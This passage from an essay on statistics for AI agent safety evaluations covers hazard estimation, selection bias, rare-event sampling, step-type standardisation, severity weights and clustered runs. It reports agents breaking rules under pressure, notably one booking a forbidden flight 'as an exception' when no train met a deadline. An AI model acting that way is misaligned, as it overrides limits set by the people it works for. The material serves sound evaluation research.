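An analyst might calculate, for each run, the share of violations that another violation directly follows, and then average these shares over runs. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, prove that this kind of average is too low even when events are independent. Their simplest example is three flips of a fair coin, where the question is how often heads follows heads:

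| Sequence | Flips that follow heads | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them have a share. The six shares average 5/12, or 42%, although the coin lands on heads half the time after any earlier result. The last two sequences contain four of the eight flips that follow heads, and three of those four are heads, but the average gives each of these sequences the same weight as a sequence with only one such flip. Adding up the counts before dividing gives the correct answer, four heads in eight flips, or 50%.

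For sequences of $n$ independent steps, each with probability $p$ of an event and $q=1-p$ of no event, Miller and Sanjurjo derive a formula for the expected average share, which simplifies to

$$\frac{np-1+q^n}{(n-1)\left(1-q^{n-1}\right)}$$

Applied to violations in 100-step runs that continue after a violation, this gives:

| True risk at every step | Expected average of per-run shares |
|---|---|
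| 0.1% | 0.051% |
| 1% | 0.59% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

At low hazards, the average of per-run shares is about half the true risk of a repeat. Almost every run with a repeat then has exactly two violations in a row. Such a run has two steps that follow a violation, one with a violation and one without, so its share is one half even though it contains a repeat. If a first violation doubled the risk at the next step from 0.1% to 0.2%, the average would be close to 0.1% and would not show the increase.

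Pooling the runs, which means dividing the total number of repeats by the total number of steps that follow a violation, removes most of the bias. If the true risk is 0.1% per step and each run has 100 steps, the expected estimate is roughly 0.09% with 100 runs and 0.099% with 1,000. But pooling gives more weight to runs with many violations, so the result can look like escalation if some runs are riskier than others from the start.

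The analyst can also use only the step after the first violation in each run, leaving out runs whose first violation is at the last step. This removes the bias completely, because each remaining run contributes one observation, which the analyst selects without regard to what happens next. In the coin example, this gives three heads in six flips. At a hazard of 0.1% over 100 steps, it discards only about 5% of the follow-up steps.

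The original dispute shows that the bias can reverse a conclusion. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky analysed basketball shots and concluded that the "hot hand", a higher chance of scoring after a streak of hits, was an illusion. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected their measure and found significant evidence of streaks in the same data. The bias grows with streak length. For a player who hits half of 100 shots, the expected share of hits after five hits in a row is 35%. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019) accepts the correction and examines how uncertain the basketball evidence remains. Correcting the bias for violations also doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only a few repeats.

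### Runs and cut-offs chosen after the outcome

Choosing runs because something went wrong in them usually makes violations look too common. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, about 9.5% of 100-step runs contain at least one. An analyst who studies only those runs would estimate a violation rate of about 1.05% per step, about ten times the true rate.

The selection also creates a steep upward trend. Every selected run must have its first violation by step 100, so a run that is still clean late on has few steps left for it. The apparent hazard at step $t$ is

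$$\frac{h}{1-(1-h)^{101-t}}$$

| Step | Hazard in all runs | Apparent hazard in runs selected for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.05% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 91 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 100% |

Estimating a hazard from a collection of failed runs, such as Who&When, would produce this pattern. These collections are useful for studying what failures look like, but the denominator has to come from all runs. AISI's rates have a proper denominator because it reviewed all 122 of its runs after its incident.

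Selection can also create an apparent pattern of repeat violations. Among 10,000 runs of 100 steps with a constant, independent risk of 0.1% per step, about 46 will contain two or more violations by chance. If investigators examine only those runs, every case will seem to show an agent that broke one rule and then broke more. A fair comparison includes every run with a violation and follows each one forward from the first, whether or not another occurs.

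Analysts can make a similar mistake within a dataset by choosing the cut-off between "early" and "late" steps after seeing where the violations fall. Suppose ten violations are scattered at random over 100 steps, with the same number of runs at risk throughout. If an analyst fixes the cut-off at step 50 in advance and uses a one-sided exact test at the 5% level, the analyst will wrongly find a rise in the violation rate in 1.1% of such datasets. If the analyst instead tries cut-offs at steps 10, 20 and so on up to 90 and reports the most significant result, the analyst will wrongly find a rise in 11% of them.

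Searching all the blocks for a spike produces even more false positives. If the ten violations fall at random, a particular ten-step block has a 7% chance of containing at least three of them, but the chance that at least one block does is 60%. To avoid this, an analyst can choose the cut-off using half of the runs and test it on the other half. The analyst can also scatter the violations at random many times, repeat the whole search each time, and count how often it finds a jump at least as large.

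### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Some violations are too rare to count in a test of practical size. Methods developed for estimating rare events in single answers from language models might help. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes methods that forecast risk at a larger scale, methods that sample many answers to one fixed prompt, and methods that estimate how often random inputs produce a particular next token. The first two are closer to the problem of agent violations, because agents vary in both the situations they face and the actions they sample.

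Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast risk from the riskiest prompts in a small test. For each prompt they calculate an *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score is approximately a straight line:

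$$\ln P(\psi_i > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit this line to the ten points and extend it to predict the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability $p$ of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, as the line predicts, $p$ is about 4.6% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

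The method assumes that the test and deployment prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the ten riskiest test prompts are enough to show the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues did not test the method when the distribution changes.

They tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts made by fitting a log-normal distribution instead were too low 72% of the time, with an average error of 2.4 orders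 of magnitude.

The average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20, for the probability that at least one answer in a large deployment would be harmful. Errors were much smaller, about 0.06 orders of magnitude, for multiple-choice questions on topics such as seeking power, where the probabilities were higher. Most of the harmful-information tests also used the probability of one prewritten answer, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. A smaller test that sampled real answers and checked them for a keyword had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

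### Importance sampling and splitting

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the risk for one fixed prompt by *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample $k$ answers $x_i$ from the unsafe version, which has probabilities $q$, and weight each answer by how likely it is under the original model, which has probabilities $p$:

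$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,J(x_i)$$

Here $J(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the unsafe version gives it 10% of the time. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01%. By contrast, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

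The method requires that the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer the original can, and that the weights don't vary too much. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two models, or switch back to the original after the first part of an answer. They choose the settings using a subset of the prompts. In tests on five models and 313 harmful requests, the method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

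The check is weaker for the rarest answers. The reference estimates come from 10,000 ordinary samples, so a prompt with a true risk of 0.01% would produce one harmful answer on average and have a 37% chance of producing none. The comparison excludes prompts whose reference samples contained no harmful answers. This is another case of selection by outcome, and it would make the reference estimates for the remaining prompts at that risk level about 1.6 times too high on average. Judge errors also affect the estimates.

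Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust the model's weights to make a rare event more common, while limiting how far the altered model moves from the original. They tested this on events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For events below one in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, 95% of repeated estimates were within about a factor of 16 of the truth, on average over the events. Each estimate used 128 samples after training. They also tested a competing method, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores answers through repeated small changes. It found no instances of events rarer than about one in 100,000. The models were small (up to 2.6 billion parameters), so performance on current agents is unknown.

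A third approach, *splitting*, samples only from the original model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that pauses a set of partly written answers at checkpoints and groups them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies answers in promising groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total weight. For example, a partial answer with weight 0.01 might become ten copies with weight 0.001 each. If two of the ten end in the event, they add 0.002 to the estimated probability.

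Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it less precise. If the grouping doesn't account for an unusual route to the event, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional very high one will balance them.

### From single answers to agent steps

These experiments mostly concern single answers to prompts that the researchers fixed or drew from a known source. But at step 50 of an agent's run, the context contains the agent's previous 49 actions and their results.

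This is a serious problem for forecasting across steps. An analyst who used the contexts at steps 1 to 10 as the test prompts to forecast the risk at steps 11 to 100 would be assuming that late contexts come from the same distribution as early ones, which rules out escalation. The analyst could still compare the forecast with real late steps to check for escalation, but because typical errors are a factor of 20 or more, the comparison could reveal only a very large rise. Forecasting fits better when each task is a prompt and the outcome is whether a run contains a violation. It can then estimate how risk grows with the number of tasks, though not how it changes within a run.

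Angell and colleagues propose, but do not test, a version of importance sampling for several turns. It weights each run by the product of the probability ratios from all its turns. If the original and unsafe agents face the same environment, the probabilities of the environment's responses cancel out, so the analyst needs only the two models' probabilities. The product can become very unstable, as Yang and colleagues explain for long outputs. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% at each of 100 steps, a run's weight can be anything from 0.00003 to about 14,000, and one run may determine the whole estimate. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a sandbox, since the unsafe agent would carry out its actions.

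Splitting avoids the unstable ratios because every action comes from the original agent. An analyst could pause runs after each tool call and copy the ones that seem closest to a violation. This requires copying the environment too, including files, accounts and any other agents. That is feasible in a simulation but not with real websites or people.

A simpler approach is to save the contexts of runs that have not yet broken a rule at, say, step 5 and step 50. The next action is then sampled many times from each context without being carried out. Each saved context is a fixed prompt, so importance sampling for a single answer applies. Averaging the results over the contexts saved at each step estimates the hazard of an attempted violation at that step. This can detect a rise from 0.001% to 0.01%, for example, which would take far too many complete runs to observe directly.

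The precision still depends on the number of runs that supplied the contexts, since sampling one context a thousand times doesn't show how other runs would behave. Small differences in context can greatly change the risk. When Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests without changing their meaning, the estimated risk often shifted by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimated risk went from about five in a trillion to 0.15%. A few dozen saved contexts could therefore miss the ones that account for most of the risk.

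Contexts that already contain a violation are also rare in ordinary runs, so it still takes many runs to test whether one violation leads to another. Researchers can write a violation into the agent's history, but the agent may respond differently to an invented history than to one it produced.

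## Steps that differ in kind and in stakes

An agent that reads a file has fewer ways to break a rule than one that edits, sends or deletes something. A single hazard for all steps is therefore an average over different kinds of step, and it changes whenever the mix of steps changes. Let $w_{t,k}$ be the share of steps of type $k$ at step number $t$, and $h_{t,k}$ the hazard for that type, both among runs in the risk set. Then

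$$h_t = \sum_k w_{t,k}\,h_{t,k}$$

Suppose that reading carries a 0.01% risk per step and writing carries 1%, from the start of the run to the end. Writing makes up 10% of early steps and 50% of late ones. With 100,000 steps in each part, the expected log is:

| Type | Early steps | Early violations | Hazard | Late steps | Late violations | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 90,000 | 9 | 0.01% | 50,000 | 5 | 0.01% |
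| Writing | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 50,000 | 500 | 1% |
| All | 100,000 | 109 | 0.11% | 100,000 | 505 | 0.51% |

The pooled hazard rises from 0.11% to 0.51%, although neither kind of step has become riskier. *Stratifying* the log, which means estimating the hazard separately for each type, shows this at once, because the first two rows are flat. *Direct standardisation* gives a single number for each part of the run by applying the separate hazards to one fixed mix of steps, with shares $w_k$:

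$$h_t^{\text{std}} = \sum_k w_k\,h_{t,k}$$

With a fixed mix of 70% reading and 30% writing, the standardised hazard is 0.7 × 0.01% + 0.3 × 1% = 0.307%, both early and late.

The choice of mix usually affects only the level of the standardised hazard, but it can reverse the trend if the hazards for different types of step change in opposite directions. Suppose the hazard for reading rose from 0.01% to 0.1% during the run and the hazard for writing fell from 1% to 0.8%. The standardised hazard would rise from 0.11% to 0.17% with the early mix but fall from 0.51% to 0.45% with the late mix. An analyst who publishes a standardised hazard should therefore also publish the hazard for each type of step.

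### Risky steps that come first

Some agents take their riskiest steps at the start, when they install software, open accounts and set permissions. Suppose this setup work makes up 50% of early steps and 10% of late ones, and reading makes up the rest. During the run, the risk of breaking a rule triples for both types of step, from 1% to 3% for setup and from 0.01% to 0.03% for reading. The pooled hazard still falls, from 0.51% to 0.33%, because fewer of the late steps are setup. If early and late steps are both standardised to 30% setup, the hazard triples from 0.31% to 0.92%.

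A formula from demography, the Kitagawa decomposition, divides the change in the pooled hazard between early steps ($E$) and late steps ($L$) into two parts:

$$h_L-h_E=\sum_k (w_{L,k}-w_{E,k})\,\frac{h_{L,k}+h_{E,k}}{2}+\sum_k (h_{L,k}-h_{E,k})\,\frac{w_{L,k}+w_{E,k}}{2}$$

The first sum is the effect of the changing mix of step types, and the second is the effect of changing risk within each type. In this example they are −0.79 and +0.61 percentage points, so the shift away from setup steps more than offsets the increase in risk within types.

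### How the mix changes in agent logs

Published logs suggest that the mix of steps coding agents take often changes during a run. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), where agents write software tests from a specification, the first few steps are mostly reading and searching, and the later ones are mostly writing and running code. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) reports a similar pattern in machine learning research tasks with a limit of 50 steps. Neither benchmark counts rule violations, so we can't use them to estimate how much the changing mix would distort a hazard curve.

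The direction of the shift also depends on the model. *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch, tracked how much code each run had produced after every turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly added code steadily, while GPT 5.4 produced nearly all of its code in a single early turn. If writing code were equally risky for all three models, this timing alone would make GPT 5.4's hazard peak early.

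Steps are hard to classify. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports that the agent observes something in the first turn of 95.8% of some 15,000 runs. But in 55.8% of runs that turn also contains an action, so only about 40% open with observation alone. The paper also notes that the common command `cat` can either display a file or write one.

Confusing the two uses would bring the false trend back. If an analyst labels a fifth of the writes in the first example as reads, the "reading" category contains 2,000 writes among 92,000 early steps and 10,000 among 60,000 late ones, and its hazard appears to rise from 0.03% to 0.18%. Stratifying corrects for changes in how steps are divided between categories, but not for changes in the mix of steps within a category. Finer categories help, but each contains fewer violations.

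Leaving out blocked calls can also distort the mix of step types. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) sorts tool calls into ten types of operation. It includes rejected calls in the total number of actions but calculates each type's share from executed calls only. That is reasonable for describing how agents work, but an analyst who counts attempts as violations needs the mix of attempted calls. If an agent attempts 50 reads and 50 writes and the environment blocks half of the writes, writes make up 50% of attempted calls but 33% of executed ones.

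### Matched contexts in RT-SAFE

A step's risk depends on its circumstances as well as its type, and analysts can standardise for both in the same way. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight models that interpret images act as delivery agents in a simulated city. In one mode the city freezes while the model decides on its next move, and in the other the city keeps moving. The average share of four-metre moves, the longest available, was 32.7% in the frozen city and 15.2% in the moving one.

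In the moving city, pedestrians were also closer and collisions more frequent. To separate the effect of these conditions from a change in behaviour, Xu and colleagues grouped decisions by two facts about the previous step: how close the nearest obstacle had been (under 2 metres, 2 to 4, at least 4, or not recorded) and whether the agent had received a collision report. This gave up to eight contexts. For each model, they calculated the share of long moves in each context, then averaged these shares, weighting each context by how often it occurred in that model's decisions across both modes combined.

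| Model | Change in share of long moves | After standardisation | 95% interval after standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | −41.7 points | −22.4 points | −26.9 to −17.3 |
| Inkling | −34.8 points | −13.4 points | −22.1 to −7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −4.8 points | +0.1 points | −3.1 to +3.9 |

Differences in context account for nearly half of Grok's change and all of Astra's. Six of the eight models still chose fewer long moves after standardisation, and this held when the researchers changed the distance boundaries. The remaining change is not necessarily due to the city's movement, because the prompt for the moving city also advised caution about longer moves.

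This analysis compares the share of long moves in two modes. It doesn't measure violations, but the same calculation would work for comparing violation rates between early and late steps. The analysis groups steps into coarse contexts, so two steps with an obstacle three metres away and no recent collision can still differ in what the agent sees.

Standardisation also requires every context to occur on both sides of the comparison. Xu and colleagues dropped contexts that appeared in only one mode, which removed just 21 of about 30,000 decisions. The loss can be much larger when comparing early and late steps. Suppose an agent publishes its work only at the end. Late steps are 40% reading, 40% writing and 20% publishing, and publishing carries a 2% risk. Half of the late violations then occur in publishing steps, and a comparison limited to shared types excludes that half. The comparison correctly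 shows no trend in reading or writing, but the log contains no evidence about whether the agent would have published more carefully at step 5. An analyst should report the excluded share of steps and violations next to the standardised hazard.

### Agents that run out of permitted options

RT-SAFE defines contexts by two facts, one of which is whether there was a recent collision, and that depends partly on the agent's own moves. Some of the 19 points that standardisation removed from Grok's change may therefore be Grok's reaction to collisions it had caused. It is harder to decide whether an analyst should remove such a reaction when the agent's earlier steps lead up to a violation.

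*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that has to get a user to Tokyo by 09:00. The task is worded urgently, and a rule forbids air travel. The agent searches the rail routes and finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late. It retries and checks alternatives until the system confirms that no permitted route meets the deadline. It then reasons that it has exhausted the trains and must book a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, the agent also finds that no permitted route meets the deadline, but it declines the task.

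On one reading, the last step is a different kind of step. Early on, the agent could look for a train without giving up its goal, but by the end only a prohibited action could achieve it. The same agent might have booked the flight at step 1 if it had been told this. On the other reading, the agent itself has changed, because the failed searches led it to treat the rule as negotiable. Jiang and Tang support both readings. They call pressure "a property of the agent's decision context" and not an internal state of the model, but they also describe a "cognitive shift" from following rules to rationalising violations.

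Their follow-up paper expresses the idea as a formula. Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, define pressure at step $t$ as

$$P_t = \sigma\left(\frac{W_t}{r_t}\,M_t\right)$$

where $W_t$ is the work still required, $r_t$ the remaining time or budget, $M_t$ the urgency conveyed by the user, and $\sigma$ the model's sensitivity. The agent breaks the rule once $P_t$ exceeds a fixed penalty for violations. Jiang and colleagues present this as a conceptual description and not something to compute. Taken literally, it favours the first reading, since the sensitivity and the penalty stay constant and only the situation gets worse.

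In tests with conflicts like the one above, the share of rule checks that GPT-4o passed fell from 71% under low pressure to 55% under high pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 69% to 47%. Newer models may behave differently. These figures average over all the steps of a run, so they don't show when the risk rose. Jiang and Tang tried shielding the part of the agent that makes decisions from both tool failures and urgent messages, which reduced Gemini's fall from 22 points to 13 but GPT-4o's only from 17 to 15. The shielding removes the frustrating history and the urgency together, so the result doesn't show which of them matters.

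A more direct test would compare a copy of the agent that had gone through the failed searches with a fresh copy given a short statement of the facts (the rule, the deadline and the lack of trains). If both booked flights equally often, the situation alone would explain the violation. If the first copy booked them more often, that would suggest the history had an effect.

### When adjustment removes real escalation

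Treating "no permitted option left" as one more step type and standardising for it can hide a rise in the hazard. Suppose that the hazard is 0.1% at ordinary steps and 5% at these dead ends, which make up 2% of early steps and 40% of late ones. The pooled hazard rises about tenfold, from 0.20% to 2.06%, but the hazard standardised to any fixed share of dead ends stays flat.

Whether the flat result is useful depends on what caused the dead ends. If a supplier's website goes offline at a set hour, the agent did not cause them, and the standardised hazard correctly shows that it responds to the same situation in the same way throughout the run. But the agent might instead cause the dead ends by repeatedly guessing a password until the system locks the account it needs. A more patient agent would still have dead ends at only 2% of late steps and a late hazard of 0.20%. The rest of the first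 agent's 2.06% late hazard results from what it did earlier in the run. Standardisation would remove that part and make the two agents look equally safe.

The same problem arises if failure changes the agent itself. An agent's hazard might double with each failed attempt, from 0.1% to 0.2%, then 0.4% and so on. If an analyst compares only steps with the same number of earlier failures, the hazard is constant within each group. This adjustment removes all of the escalation, because the number of failures causes it. Statisticians call the number of failures a *mediator* here, since it lies on the causal path between the earlier events and the outcome.

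An agent partly chooses how many of its steps are reads and how many are writes. An agent asked only to compare two contracts might start editing them late in the run. Standardising for step type would hide this change, much as a rate per opportunity hides an agent's tendency to seek out opportunities to break rules.

An analyst can first standardise for conditions that the agent could not influence, such as the type of task or a fixed order of stages. This estimate shows how much more dangerous runs become for any reason connected with the agent's conduct. A second estimate, which also adjusts for dead ends and step types, shows whether the agent behaves differently in similar situations. A large gap between the two means that the agent is getting into riskier situations. The mix of tasks needs particular care because impossible tasks may run longest and so supply more of the late steps.

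### Three measures of severity on one log

So far, every violation has counted the same. A misnamed file and a deleted customer database are both violations, but an operator cares far more about the second. Suppose that runs continue after a violation and that the log has 10,000 early steps and 10,000 late ones:

| | Early | Late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor violations | 40 | 16 | −60% |
| Serious violations | 4 | 16 | +300% |
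| Grave violations | 2 | 2 | none |
| Count of all violations | 46 | 34 | −26% |
| Weighted sum (weights 1, 5 and 25) | 110 | 146 | +33% |
| Rate of grave violations per step | 0.02% | 0.02% | none |

The agent improves when measured by the count of violations, gets worse by their weighted sum, and stays the same by the rate of grave violations. The average weight per violation rises from 2.4 to 4.3. This is a rise in severity but not escalation as defined here, because violations as a whole do not become more likely.

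None of the three summary measures is precise. The count falls by 12 and the weighted sum rises by 36, with standard errors of about 9 and 55 respectively if violations are independent. Most of the uncertainty in the sum comes from the two grave violations in each half, because each has a weight of 25. The unchanged rate of grave violations is equally weak evidence, because four events are compatible with anything from a fourteenfold fall to a fourteenfold rise. The clearest changes are in the separate counts of minor and serious violations, which all three summaries obscure.

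RT-SAFE reports a real disagreement of this kind between measures, though it compares a frozen city with a moving one instead of early steps with late ones. Collisions rose from 3.3 per run in the frozen city to 40.7 in the moving one. Crashes with vehicles, which end a run immediately, fell from 25 to 17 in 288 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Traffic violations, the only events that break an explicit traffic rule, fell slightly, from 0.22 to 0.18 per run.

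Xu and colleagues combine such events into a penalty for a different comparison. The penalty adds collisions, contacts with hazards such as oil or water, and ten times the number of traffic violations. They state that the multiplier is a choice, not a measurement of physical harm, and report no results for other values. Applying the formula to the averages for the two modes gives a penalty of 6.9 in the frozen city and 44.3 in the moving one. The choice of ten makes little difference here, because a traffic violation would have to count roughly a thousand times as much as a collision to reverse the order.

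Another common approach is to score each run for severity. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has four language models rate each run from 0 to 5, and reports the average score and the share of runs that score at least 3. These two measures can diverge. An agent that always scores 2 has the same average as one that scores 5 in 40% of runs and 0 in the rest, but their shares are 0% and 40%. The share also wouldn't change if every score of 3 became a 5. The scale mixes harm with intent, because it places negligent acts at 2 or below and intentional violations at 3 or above, so a careless act that destroys a database could score lower than a deliberate but trivial one.

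### Who sets the weights

Any weighted sum depends on somebody's judgement about how much worse one violation is than another. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, provide a formal language for writing rules about the order and content of an agent's tool calls. An agent's compliance score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the violated rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}$$

Elkoussy and Perez point out that nothing in the formal language determines the weights. For their own tests they chose these:

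| What the rule checks | Weight |
|---|---|
| Order of the whole sequence of calls | 4.0 |
| Order of particular pairs of calls | 3.0 |
| Number of calls to each tool | 3.0 |
| Choice between permitted and forbidden branches | 2.0 |
| Inputs taken directly from the instructions | 1.5 |
| Exact inputs, including calculated values | 1.0 |

The weights suit the tests, in which agents follow set procedures with simple arithmetic tools. Exact inputs have the lowest weight so that one early arithmetic error doesn't ruin the whole score. But the same weights could be badly wrong as a measure of harm. Suppose a payment procedure has one rule of each kind. An agent that paid 100,000 dollars instead of a correctly calculated 1,000 would violate only the rule on exact inputs and lose 1 of 14.5 points, or 7% of the score. Making two harmless lookups in the wrong order would violate the first two rules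 and lower the score by 48%.

The number of rules on a topic also acts as a hidden weight. If an operator writes ten rules about the order of calls and one about payments, call order dominates the score even when all the rules are weighted equally.

AgentLTL also assigns each rule one of four severity levels, which determine how the software responds to a violation during the run. At the lowest level, it logs a warning and lets the call through. At the second, it blocks the call and warns the agent, but allows the call if the agent immediately repeats it exactly. At the third, it blocks the call and can end the run after repeated attempts. At the highest, it ends the run at once. These levels don't affect the compliance score, so a rule can have the highest severity and the lowest weight. Analysts cannot assume that either the severity levels or the weights measure harm.

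Elkoussy and Perez expect domain experts to write the rules in real deployments, and say they haven't studied how mistakes in the rules affect the scores. Experts may know which errors are dangerous but can still disagree about how many minor privacy breaches are as bad as one lost payment. The operator, its customers and a regulator may also rank the same violations differently.

Analysts can limit the influence of any one ranking by fixing the weights before they see the results, publishing the count at each level, and stating which weights would change the conclusion. In the invented log, if a minor violation has a weight of 1, the weighted sum rises from the first half to the second whenever a serious violation has a weight above 2. The weight of a grave violation doesn't affect the size of the rise, because each half contains two grave violations.

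## Runs that are not independent of one another

The intervals for rare violations were calculated as if every run, or every step, were independent. In practice, violations in different runs are often correlated. They may have a *shared cause*, such as the same task, model or prompt, a fault in the environment, or opening steps that researchers copied from one saved run. The runs may also be in *contact*, meaning that one agent's actions reach another through a message, a file or a password left in a shared folder. Removing the other runs could change an agent's behavior if the runs were in contact, but not if they only shared a cause.

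Bouke audited 22 published incidents alongside the evaluations. In 19 of them, an environment meant to be isolated had an open route to the internet, which affects every run in that environment. In some runs of the AISI incident, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that its challenge had no solution. Seven incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents communicated through a channel that nobody had intended to provide.

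### The design effect

Suppose an evaluation has $m$ runs on each task, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same task. The *design effect* is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of an estimated rate, compared with independent runs:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If an evaluation has 1,000 runs, 50 on each of 20 tasks, and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the runs give about as much information as 170 independent ones. If 10% of the runs contain a violation, the 95% interval is 5.5% to 14.5%. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of 8.1% to 11.9%.

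The correlation also equals the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. At an overall rate of 10%, $\rho$ would be 0.1 if half the tasks had a violation rate of 0.5% and the other half 19.5%. Once an analyst has a good estimate for each of the 20 tasks, more runs on them add little. With 500 runs per task, the 10,000 runs would count as 196 independent runs, and no number of runs on these 20 tasks would count as more than 200. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 200 tasks, with five runs each, would make them count as 714.

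A very small correlation still matters if the clusters are large. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 0.1% per step and the other half 1%, and runs continue after a violation. The correlation between two steps on the same task is only 0.0037, because most of the variation from step to step is chance. But a task with 50 runs of 100 steps has 5,000 steps, which gives a design effect of 19.5. Treating every step as independent would overstate the effective sample size almost twentyfold.

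A log without violations has the same problem, and because its outcomes don't vary, the analyst has to estimate $\rho$ from other data. If 1,000 clean runs are equivalent to only 170 independent ones, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% instead of 0.3%.

### The correlation behind a published interval

Shen and colleagues ran each of their 103 cases five times per model. Their main measure uses matched pairs of runs, both after a long history, in which the user repeated the rule in one run but not in the other. A pair counts if the agent completed the task in both runs but broke the rule only in the run without the reminder. For GPT-5.5, 11.5% of 515 pairs counted, with a 95% interval of 6.4% to 17.1% that accounts for each case contributing five pairs.

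If all 515 pairs were independent, the interval would be 8.7% to 14.3%, about half as wide. Width grows with the square root of the variance, so squaring the ratio of the two widths estimates the design effect. For GPT-5.5, this is $(10.7/5.5)^2$, or about 3.8. Solving $1+4\rho = 3.8$ gives a correlation of about 0.7. The same calculation works for the other models, and the table includes three of them:

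| Model | Rate | Published interval | Interval if independent | Design effect | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 6.4–17.1% | 8.7–14.3% | 3.8 | 137 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 6.8% | 3.3–11.4% | 4.6–9.0% | 3.5 | 148 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.8% | 21.6–34.2% | 23.9–31.7% | 2.7 | 194 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 9.1% | 5.6–13.0% | 6.6–11.6% | 2.2 | 232 |

With five repetitions, the design effect cannot exceed 5, which it would reach if every repetition of a case ended the same way. GPT-5.5's design effect is fairly close to 5, so its 412 pairs beyond the first repetition add about as much information as 34 new cases would.

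The correlation can change a comparison between models. Treating all pairs as independent makes the difference between GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 look statistically significant, at 2.6 standard errors. With the published intervals, it is about 1.4. The second figure is not quite right either, because both models attempted the same 103 cases, and a case that is hard for both affects both rates. Comparing the models case by case would remove this shared effect.

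Repeating the same cases also produces misleadingly small error bars, which measure only how much the result changes when the model tries those cases again. For Qwen3.5-4B, the standard deviation of the rate across the five repetitions was only 1.5 points. This leaves out the uncertainty about how the model would do on other cases, which accounts for most of the width of the published interval.

Shen and colleagues' safeguard, which restores rules from earlier in the conversation and checks actions before they take effect, gives a more extreme example. With it, Qwen3.5-4B's failure rate was 1.9% with a standard deviation of 0.0, or exactly two of the 103 cases in each of the five repetitions. If the same two cases failed each time, the ten recorded failures amount to only two independent ones. The exact 95% interval for 2 failures in 103 cases is 0.2% to 6.8%, while 10 independent failures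 in 515 would give 0.9% to 3.5%.

### Resampling whole clusters

The design effect formula assumes clusters of equal size and a simple rate. A *cluster bootstrap* works for uneven clusters and for almost any statistic, including a difference between early and late hazards. It creates many artificial datasets by drawing whole clusters at random from the real one.

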